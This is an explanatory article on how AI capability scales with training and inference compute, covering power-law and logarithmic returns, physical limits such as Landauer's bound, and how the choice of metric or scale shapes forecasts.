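# Logarithmic and power-law returns of AI capability to compute

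## What compute, power laws and logarithmic returns are

Compute, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train or run an AI system. Developers have increased it many millions of times over since the early 2010s. On many scales of capability, each tenfold increase in compute has raised scores by roughly the same amount. Such returns are called logarithmic. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. On some other scales, the relation is closer to a power law, in which ten times the compute multiplies the score by a fixed factor, often a small one. In both cases, later operations usually add less than earlier ones. Physics allows compute to grow by many more factors of ten. The value of that growth depends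 on which curve holds, how far it extends, and how useful the gains would be at such large amounts of compute.

### Training, reinforcement learning and inference

Modern AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called weights, or parameters. To train the network, an algorithm feeds it an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The first stage of training a language model is pre-training, in which the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in stretches of text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

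Reinforcement learning comes later, in the phase developers call post-training. The model attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that, roughly, pre-training gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

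Inference is the use of a trained model, and each use requires compute. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more of it than systems that answer straight away. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. This shift makes extrapolation harder, because a curve fitted to pre-training compute may not hold for compute used in post-training or inference.

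### FLOP and orders of magnitude

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines it as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which are numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. One multiplication is one FLOP. (FLOP per second is a different thing, the speed of a chip, and writers often use "flops" for both.)

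A collection from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, presents two ways to estimate the FLOP in a training run. The first is based on the hardware. *The Transistor Cliff* (Constantin, 2023) multiplies the training time by the number of processors, the peak speed of each, and the share of that peak they achieve. For example, a hypothetical run of 100 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of that, would use about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The second is based on the model and uses a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token of training text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on at least 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

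Large compute figures are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The number of orders of magnitude between two quantities is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, so a doubling is about 0.3 and a millionfold increase is six. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives training compute of 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before, or a little under two orders of magnitude more. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

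Multiplying quantities adds their orders of magnitude. If a forecast counts the tenfold increases in compute that remain before a physical limit, an error of a factor of a thousand in that limit changes the count by only three.

### Three kinds of return

The table compares three invented curves that all start at a score of 10. The variable x is compute as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Compute, x | Linear: 10x | Power law: 10x^0.3 | Logarithmic: 10 + 10 log₁₀ x |
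|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 40 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 79 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 631 | 70 |

With linear returns, ten times the compute gives ten times the score. With power-law returns, the score y depends on compute x as y = kx^a, where k is a constant and a is the exponent. If a = 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the score. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, for example ten.

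The power law and the logarithmic curve agree on the first tenfold increase, so data from that range alone could not distinguish them. After that they separate, slowly at first and then enormously. After twenty orders of magnitude, the power law gives ten million and the logarithmic curve gives 210. Much of the difficulty in predicting what vastly more compute would achieve arises because the data cover only a few orders of magnitude, and curves that fit them about equally well can diverge beyond that range.

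### Reading logarithmic axes

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiplications, rather than equal additions as on an ordinary axis, so the gap from 1 to 10 is as wide as the gap from 10 to 100. The same curve can therefore look quite different depending on which axes are used.

On a plot with two ordinary axes, linear returns make a straight line, while the power law and the logarithmic curve rise quickly at first and then more slowly. These plots are hard to use for AI because the last tenfold increase in compute takes up nine tenths of the width, which crowds everything earlier into the left edge.

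Logarithmic returns form a straight line on a semi-log plot, which has compute on a logarithmic axis and the score on a linear one. The line's slope is the gain in score for each tenfold increase in compute. On the same plot, the power law curves upward, and linear returns curve upward much more steeply.

A power law is a straight line on log-log axes, because taking logarithms of both sides of y = kx^a gives log y = log k + a log x, the equation of a line with slope a. Linear returns also plot as a straight line, with a slope of 1, while a logarithmic curve flattens out.

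A straight line on a semi-log plot shows steady progress per order of magnitude of compute, but diminishing progress per operation. In the table's logarithmic column, the first ten-point gain takes 9 units of extra compute, the next takes 90 and the one after that 900. If y = A + b log₁₀ x, the gain from one more unit of compute is b/(x ln 10), which is inversely proportional to x. Forethought's essay makes this point about a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1, in which accuracy on a hard mathematics contest rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Equal gains in accuracy therefore need exponentially more compute, a pattern that computer scientists associate with brute force.

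On a log-log plot, whether returns diminish depends on the line's slope. A rising line with a slope below 1 means diminishing returns per operation. With a slope of 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the gain from a further operation about fivefold. A slope of 1 would mean constant returns, and a steeper one increasing returns. Readers have to work out the slope from the numbers on the axes, because plotting software tends to stretch the axes until the line runs from corner to corner, whatever its slope.

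A claim of diminishing returns to compute always depends on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose that some benefit doubles with every ten points on the logarithmic scale in the table. Measured by that benefit, the same machine with the same data follows a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.3.

### Loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it is the scale with the longest record of smooth curves. In Raschka's example, a model is given the first three words of "I really like chocolate" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3, and certainty gives zero. The model's loss is the average over many tokens of text not used in training, and lower is better. It is also called cross-entropy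 loss or log-perplexity. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, called the irreducible loss, because it could not always be sure of the next word. For example, "I really like" could also be followed by "coffee".

Loss falls as compute rises, so its power law has a negative exponent. Constantin summarises OpenAI's 2020 result as about 11% lower loss for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, six tenfold increases, or a millionfold increase in total, halve the loss. This agrees with Forethought's reading of the original graph, where loss falls from 6 to 3 over the same range.

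OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in AI only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a good predictor on a very large body of data. He published the company's loss figures alongside the argument, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Because loss is a logarithm, the later rate means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct next token rises by 17% a year, compared with about 2% a year at the earlier rate.

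Loss is an imperfect measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss covers only pre-training and that it depends on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. Users saw large improvements over that time, which Mowshowitz attributes almost entirely to post-training and the move to reasoning models.

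### Effective compute

OpenAI's graph is also awkward because its horizontal axis shows dates rather than training FLOP, which Raschka would have preferred. Over time, developers use more compute and also learn to use it better, and a plot against dates mixes the two effects.

Effective compute is the measure usually used to combine training compute and software progress on one axis. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software, which includes training data as well as algorithms. If a new method reaches the same score as an old one with a third of the operations, 10^25 FLOP spent with the new method count as 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, measured against the base year in which the old method was current. On a plot of capability against the logarithm of raw compute, the new method shifts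 the whole curve left by about half an order of magnitude.

That picture assumes that the old and new curves are parallel. Forethought's essay accepts this assumption. If better quality took exponentially more compute before a year of algorithmic progress, it still does afterwards, but with a lower constant in front. Epoch AI is less sure, and cites an experiment in which the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If efficiency gains grow with scale like this, the slope changes too, and a single multiplier is right only near the scale where it was measured. The experiment was tiny compared with real training runs, so it doesn't settle how frontier models behave, but it is reason to treat effective compute as an approximation and use it with some caution, especially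 over long extrapolations.

### The question, and the order of the estimate

If each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar or smaller gain in capability, do limits that are many tenfold increases away matter?

Further progress might become too expensive for anyone to pay for long before it reached physical limits. On a logarithmic curve, the tenth tenfold increase in compute takes a billion times as much compute as the first and produces the same gain. The main counterargument, from Forethought's essay, is that early believers in scaling, such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, were impressed by these poor returns because there was so much room to increase spending and because the eventual benefits might be worth far more than the money spent. Financial returns could also rise much faster than any technical score.

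The essay cites an estimate that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. As long as compute grows exponentially, logarithmic returns produce equal gains in capability over equal periods, so a graph of capability over time would not show diminishing returns until compute growth slowed.

To estimate how much more capable AI could become with the remaining compute, a forecaster first counts the orders of magnitude between today's largest training runs and the physical limits. The worked examples use increases of 3, 11 and 20 orders of magnitude. The forecaster then chooses a scale of capability, fits a curve to past results on that scale and extends it to those increases. Better algorithms account for some of the past gains, so the forecaster next separates their effect from that of raw compute. The forecaster then estimates when each increase could happen,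 which depends on how fast compute can keep growing, and how much the gains would matter in practice, since a hundred points on some scale may mean a great deal or very little. All these steps are needed to judge whether the distant limits matter.

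## Counting the orders of magnitude left before physical limits

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such runs. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI has probably carried out a bigger run since. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. The chips are from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, and each can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If the run lasted 100 days at 40% of that speed, both guesses, it took about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The worked examples start from 10^27 FLOP, which is probably right to within a factor of three.

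These figures leave out the experiments that come before a final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* also excludes them, so its figure for GPT-5 is smaller than for GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5.

The size of a run is the product of five factors:

FLOP in the run = FLOP per joule × joules captured per year × AI's share of that energy × the run's share of AI compute × length in years

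Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, according to *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The world uses about 10^20 joules of electricity a year, and *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of it in 2025. Together, these rough figures give about 3 × 10^29 FLOP for all AI that year, if every chip ran at full speed. Training Grok 4 took a few tenths of one percent of that.

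### Landauer's limit

Thermodynamics limits the first factor, operations per joule. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat.

Suppose a memory stores one bit as the position of a single gas molecule in a box divided by a partition, with left for 0 and right for 1. To erase the bit, a machine has to leave the molecule on the left, whichever side it started on. It can remove the partition, so that the molecule moves through the whole box, and then push it into the left half with a piston. The pressure of one molecule is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and V is the volume. Adding up pressure times change in volume as the volume halves gives the piston's work, kT ln 2. The molecule is no hotter at the end than at the start, so all of this energy leaves the box as heat.

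The same result holds for any kind of memory. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, so at temperature T they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum energy to erase one bit is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Bérut and colleagues tested the principle in 2012 with a microscopic bead in a laser trap. The heat per erasure approached the minimum, kT ln 2, only as they made each erasure slower. Working computers erase bits much faster. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) gives 10^5 times the minimum as typical for the best current logic gates.

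The minimum energy to erase a bit is proportional to the chip's temperature, but on Earth, cooling the chip doesn't lower the overall minimum, because a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the total work per erased bit comes to kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the room.

### From erased bits to FLOP

Converting erasures per joule into FLOP per joule requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases 8, and Davidson and colleagues add a little for intermediate steps. This gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^13 they take as today's best.

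Ten erasures is close to the minimum for an irreversible operation of this kind. That figure counts mainly the information lost between input and output and leaves out the steps in between. A real 8-bit multiplier forms 64 one-bit products and adds them in columns, using several hundred logic gates. A conventional gate discards information each time it operates, whether or not the final answer depends on that information. Several hundred erasures per operation is therefore a more realistic estimate for an ordinary circuit, even a very good one.

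Reliable switching also raises the energy needed for each erasure. Thermal noise pushes a switch over an energy barrier E with a probability of about e^(-E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2, that probability is one half, and the switch is useless. A chip with 10^11 transistors, each switching a billion times a second, makes about 3 × 10^27 switches in a year. To expect less than one error among them, the designer needs a barrier of about 63kT, roughly 90 times Landauer's minimum, and conventional chips dissipate the switching energy every time. Error correction could lower the required barrier somewhat, but it would require more operations.

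| Erasures per FLOP | Energy per erasure, as a multiple of kT ln 2 | FLOP per joule | Orders of magnitude above 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 × 10^19 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 × 10^18 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 × 10^17 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3 × 10^15 | 2.5 |

Four of the six and a half orders of magnitude depend on assumptions about circuits, because Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy per bit erased but not how many bits a computation erases.

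### The limit for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues took an engineering approach. They modelled chips made with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors, and divided the energy of an operation into the part used by transistors and the part used by wires.

The transistor part is the energy per switch times the number of switches per operation. The estimates range from 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, or about 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, and from 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. The wire part arises because a wire next to other metal stores charge, so the chip has to charge and discharge it to send a signal. This energy is the capacitance per metre times the length of a wire, the number of wires and the square of the voltage. At the middle of the estimated ranges, the two parts are about equal, so perfect transistors alone would only double the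 efficiency.

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. At 4-bit precision, the results had a geometric mean of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so the figure falls to 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits, about 200 times the H100's efficiency, or 2.3 orders of magnitude higher. They estimate a 50% chance that improvement will end before that point, and give a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

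The 4-bit figure is close to the last row of the table, which came from applying Landauer's limit to realistic circuits with reliable switching. Both calculations rest on similar guesses about switches, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid nearly all erasure by keeping every intermediate result, copying out the answer, and then running the calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. This method takes extra time and memory, but it has no fixed minimum heat per operation.

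Hardware for this would probably use adiabatic switching, in which the circuit moves charge slowly and recovers most of the energy. Charging a capacitance C to voltage V through a resistance R over a long time t wastes about CV² × RC/t, so a circuit that runs ten times slower wastes a tenth as much energy per operation. It also performs a tenth as many operations per second, so it uses a hundredth of the power. The same power supply could therefore run a hundred times as many circuits, which together would do ten times as much computation.

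Each order of magnitude gained this way therefore takes two orders of magnitude more hardware, until leakage currents prevent further gains. Reversible computing would raise the maximum number of operations per joule, possibly by a lot, and chip supply would then become the tighter limit. Ho and colleagues mention adiabatic computing as one of the radical changes that training runs above 10^35 FLOP would likely require.

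### Energy on Earth and from the Sun

Davidson and colleagues divide the possible growth in AI's energy supply on Earth into two steps. AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%, and solar power could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000 times. The product is 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to five. Capturing everything the Sun emits would increase the supply by another factor of a billion, or nine orders of magnitude.

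Increasing world energy use 3,000-fold, from about 5 × 10^20 joules a year, would bring it to 1.5 × 10^24. That is almost a third of the Earth's whole yearly energy budget, which *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts at 5 × 10^24 joules. *GATE* allows computing only 1% of this budget. Davidson and colleagues' figures would give AI around six times that amount, so choosing between the two changes the count of remaining orders of magnitude by less than one.

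### The run's share and its length

The last two factors have little room to grow compared with the others. Extending a run from 100 days to nine months would add 0.4 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI found that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would slow, but the distant limits would not change much.

The largest training run's share of the world's AI compute is less certain, and a forecaster who applies a tally for the total to a single run has to assume that this share stays the same. Shares can change within a year. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together, up from a smaller share a year before, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If one run took all the world's AI compute for a year, instead of a few tenths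 of a percent, it would gain about 2.5 orders of magnitude. If developers move chips from training to serving users, the largest run will grow more slowly than the total.

### The 2025 tally and the headroom marks

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude, as rounded by Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Chips that approach Landauer's limit | 6 |
| Energy captured on Earth, including AI's larger share | 5 |
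| All the energy the Sun emits | 9 more |
| Better software | 13 |

The +11 mark is the sum of the first two rows, and adding the third gives +20. From a start of 10^27 FLOP, these correspond to single training runs of 10^38 and 10^47 FLOP. Both marks are approximate, since they come from an essay that Davidson and colleagues describe as a rough research note. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute grows about fivefold a year, which would use up a little over one order of magnitude of this headroom between February 2025 and December 2026. However, the first two rows add up to 12 before rounding, so +11 is still a reasonable figure.

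The +3 mark, at 10^30 FLOP, represents the near term rather than a physical limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, already under discussion for 2030, would support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The mark is slightly above that range.

The marks exclude software because they count raw compute. The 13 orders of magnitude for software come from comparing AI training with human learning. Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP and guessed that GPT-6 would take 10^29, a gap of five orders. They add 4 to 12 more for better data and for algorithms better than the brain's, which gives a range of 9 to 17 with a midpoint of 13. The actual model, GPT-6 Astra, probably took closer to 10^27 FLOP, which would shrink the first gap to three orders and the midpoint to 11.

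The +11 mark can be checked by multiplying the ceilings directly. At 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, and with a fifth of 1.5 × 10^24 joules a year going to AI, all the AI on Earth could perform about 10^43 FLOP a year, five orders of magnitude above the mark. About half the difference arises because the run uses only a small share of AI compute. The rest comes from rounding down, a starting efficiency that suits low-precision chips, and applying a share of electricity to a total for all energy.

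More cautious assumptions lower the ceiling again. *GATE* combines 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, the 4-bit figure for conventional chips, with 1% of the Earth's energy budget to get a cap of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year for the whole world, with a range from 8 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^41. Ho and colleagues assume 16-bit operations and the world's energy use in 2021, which gives 10^35 FLOP a year. A run at the +11 mark would need about half of *GATE*'s yearly cap on conventional chips, but only a tiny part of the yearly total possible on chips near Landauer's limit.

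### Double counting and mixed precision

The easiest mistake is to count the same gains twice. The six orders of magnitude from chips already include the two that remain for conventional designs, so adding them together would wrongly give eight. Energy and chip production also overlap. Davidson and colleagues measure the growth of chip production by the energy it would use, so adding a separate factor for the number of chips would count that growth twice.

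A tally of the remaining orders of magnitude should count the gain from low-precision arithmetic only once, under either hardware or software. When developers train models with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, chips perform more operations per joule, which looks like hardware progress. But the change also depends on new training methods, so a study of algorithms might count the same gain as software progress.

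Mixing precisions also distorts comparisons of hardware efficiency. If a forecaster divides the 4-bit limit of 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule by the H100's 16-bit efficiency of 1.4 × 10^12, efficiency seems able to improve about 3,600-fold. With 16-bit figures for both, the improvement is 200-fold, so the extra 1.2 orders of magnitude come entirely from the mismatch in precision. Comparing *GATE*'s cap with past training runs creates a similar problem, because most of those runs used 16-bit arithmetic.

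The same goes for erasures. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assigns 128 erasures to each operation because it counts one for every input bit of two 64-bit numbers. For two 8-bit numbers, the same rule gives 16, which is much closer to the ten that Davidson and colleagues assign.

The size of a training run in FLOP also depends on numerical precision. Current chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time can produce twice the FLOP count, but the model does not necessarily learn twice as much. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, avoids this problem by using 16-bit performance throughout, to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

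### The quantum and cosmological bounds

Quantum mechanics limits how fast any physical system can compute, however little heat it gives off. Hans Bremermann derived an early version of this limit in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) by combining Einstein's E = mc² with the quantum relation between energy and frequency, E = hf, where h is Planck's constant. This gives a mass m a maximum frequency of mc²/h, or about 10^50 bits a second for one kilogram.

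Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin made the limit more rigorous in *The Maximum Speed of Dynamical Evolution* (1998). They proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest state needs at least h/(4E) to move to a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the first. Each operation requires at least one such move, so the system can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. This bound is much looser than Landauer's because the computer only has to contain the energy, not use it up.

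Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram computer in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). If all of its mass were available as energy, E would be 9 × 10^16 joules and the limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. At that rate, the computer would need about a fifth of a millisecond to perform as many operations as a run at the +20 mark. The limit counts elementary operations on bits, so if each FLOP took a thousand of them, the run would take about a fifth of a second. If the computer filled one litre, it would be a ball of radiation and particles at more than 10^8 kelvin, and nobody knows how to build or program one.

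In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), Lloyd extended the calculation to the observable universe. Multiplying its energy by its age and by 4/h gives, very roughly, 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. That is 93 orders of magnitude above today's largest runs, if each operation counts as a full FLOP. On a capability scale with logarithmic returns, those 93 orders of magnitude would bring less than five times the gain from the first 20.

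## Choosing a scale on which to measure capability

A forecaster who knows how many orders of magnitude of compute remain must still choose a scale on which to measure capability, and that choice can determine whether the gain looks large or negligible before anyone collects data. Suppose a system gets 10% of the steps in some kind of work wrong. Multiplying its compute by some factor cuts the error rate to 1%, and multiplying by the same factor again cuts it to 0.1%.

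| Error rate | Percent correct | Orders of magnitude of error removed | Steps in a row with an even chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1 | 7 |
| 1% | 99 | 2 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 3 | 693 |

Percent correct rises by 9 points and then by 0.9, so progress seems to have almost stopped. Orders of magnitude of error removed, which engineers call nines of reliability, rise by one each time, so returns look logarithmic. If errors are independent, the number of error-free steps grows about tenfold each time, which is a power law. All three columns describe the same system, and a reader can calculate any one from another. Unlike the other two scales, percent correct is bounded, with a maximum of 100.

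### The case that cheap models catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will let models trained on small budgets catch up with the best ones. It imagines two developers who each start with $1,000 of training compute, about 10^20 FLOP. One spends $1,000 on every new model, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Each year, cheaper computation multiplies both developers' effective compute by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the fixed-budget developer and 14-fold for the frontier developer.

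To turn effective compute C into loss, they use a published scaling law, L = 1070 C^-0.155 + 1.7, where 1.7 is the irreducible loss. The gap between the developers is then

1070 × (C_fixed^-0.155 − C_frontier^-0.155)

On this scale, the gap starts at zero and peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years. It then shrinks because the frontier model has little reducible loss left, while the fixed-budget model's loss is still falling. The gap is down to 0.09 after ten years. After twenty it is only 0.01, even though the frontier developer then uses 10^11 times as much compute as its rival, a ratio equal to the +11 headroom mark.

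The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With 0.057, from OpenAI's 2020 work, the peak comes after about ten years. It is also hard to say whether a gap of 0.01 is small. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The amount is inversely proportional to the gap, so it rises from about 13 tokens at the peak to 220 after twenty years, which is still only a long paragraph.

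Real data partly support the argument. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had closed much of the gap to the best model. When they grouped models by size instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. More recently, *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that models in 2026 were closer to the leader than models in 2025 were. The budgets for many of the trailing models were probably growing too, so this is weak evidence about fixed budgets.

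Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning or synthetic data, where a model is no longer learning to match a fixed body of human text. They also note that a tiny difference in skill may decide who wins a contest.

### Meek and mighty metrics

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a group that includes all three authors of the earlier paper, traced the convergence to one property of loss, which is that it has a floor. Their framework applies to any metric P(C) that varies smoothly with compute and never gets worse as compute grows. (If a bigger model does worse, its developer can keep the smaller one.) Two developers start with the same compute, C₀, and multiply it every year by a and b, where b > a > 1. The metric is "meek" if, for every choice of a, b and C₀,

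P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Otherwise the metric is "mighty". On a mighty metric, the gap can grow forever or settle at some constant above zero.

Every bounded metric is meek, meaning that the gap between two developers' scores closes as their compute grows without end. A score that never falls as compute grows and can't pass a ceiling must approach a limit. Both developers' scores approach the same limit, though at different speeds, so the gap between them shrinks toward zero. This applies to percent correct, win rates and loss with its sign reversed. The proof assumes nothing about AI except that more compute doesn't lower the score.

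An unbounded metric can also be meek, but only if it grows more slowly than log log C, as the square root of log log C does. Metrics that grow at least as fast as log log C are mighty. The theorem excludes metrics that alternate forever between growing quickly and stalling. The logarithms of the two developers' compute, t log a + log C₀ and t log b + log C₀, move further apart every year, so any metric that is linear in log C is mighty. But the ratio of those logarithms approaches log b / log a, so taking the logarithm again gives a difference that approaches a constant. At the example's growth rates of 14 and 3.9, that constant is about 0.66 in natural logarithms. To gain one unit of log log C from today's 10^27 FLOP, a developer would need about 10^73 FLOP.

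Logarithmic returns are therefore well on the mighty side, even though they look poor per operation. Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time rather than exponentially, although gaps then take longer to close.

The same capability can be measured with a metric that has an upper limit or one that doesn't. In their example, one software engineer checks an AI agent's code every few hours and cares how often it is right, which cannot exceed 100%. Another wants to hand over the longest project that the agent can finish with tolerable reliability. The first engineer will eventually stop noticing the difference between cheap and expensive models, but the second will continue to notice it.

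The headroom marks show how far apart these views are. Under the same scaling law, and with some simplifying assumptions about how errors arise, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. For a system that starts with a 10% error rate, that gives:

| Orders of magnitude above today | Percent correct | Orders of magnitude of error removed | Steps in a row with an even chance of no error |
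|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 1.0 | 7 |
| +3 | 96.6 | 1.5 | 20 |
| +11 | 99.8 | 2.7 | 350 |
| +20 | 99.99 | 4.1 | 8,700 |

Going from +11 to +20 adds 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, or makes the chain of steps 25 times longer.

The theorems are limited for this purpose, though, because they describe what happens as compute goes to infinity, and physical limits will stop its growth well before that. A bounded metric whose ceiling only begins to matter 40 orders of magnitude from now is meek, yet it would look unbounded up to the +20 mark. A forecaster therefore needs to know both whether there is a ceiling and how far away it is.

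Gaps on meek metrics can also be large before they shrink. Fogelson and colleagues projected both kinds of metric from an older trend in which the frontier model's time horizon doubles every seven months. They assumed that the fixed-budget model's time horizon grows at 55% of that rate from March 2023. With their constants, the gap in success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls below 0.1 points by 2040. By then, the frontier model's time horizon is about 8,000 times as long as the fixed-budget model's. They present this as an illustration, not a forecast.

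Some rewards fit neither category. If a government gives a contract to the developer whose model scores highest, the frontier developer can win every time even as its lead shrinks towards zero.

### Ordinal and interval scales

A more basic objection is that none of these scales measures capability in equal steps, so the shape of a curve is weak evidence of how capability itself grows.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales to AI. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race, so any transformation that preserves the order is equally valid. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the sizes of differences are also meaningful, so the only transformations allowed are changes of unit and zero point (ax + b with a > 0). A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense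 to call one value twice another.

A claim of diminishing returns compares the sizes of gains, so it needs at least an interval scale. If a test only ranks models, a curve that flattens, a straight line and a curve that steepens can all represent the same results equally well.

Some scales do aim for equal intervals. Epoch AI describes its Capabilities Index, which infers a single ability score from many benchmarks, as linear. In theory, a ten-point rise should be as impressive from 140 to 150 as from 100 to 110. The statistical model behind the index, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is

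score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If α is 1, one unit of capability takes a model from 27% to 50% on one benchmark, or from 88% to 95% on an easier one. These count as equal gains because the equation makes them equal.

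Now replace C with ln S. The equation becomes

score = S^α / (S^α + e^(αD))

and it predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. No benchmark result could favour C over S. But if C is linear in the logarithm of compute, then S is a power law in compute, and a forecaster who plotted S would report exponential growth over time.

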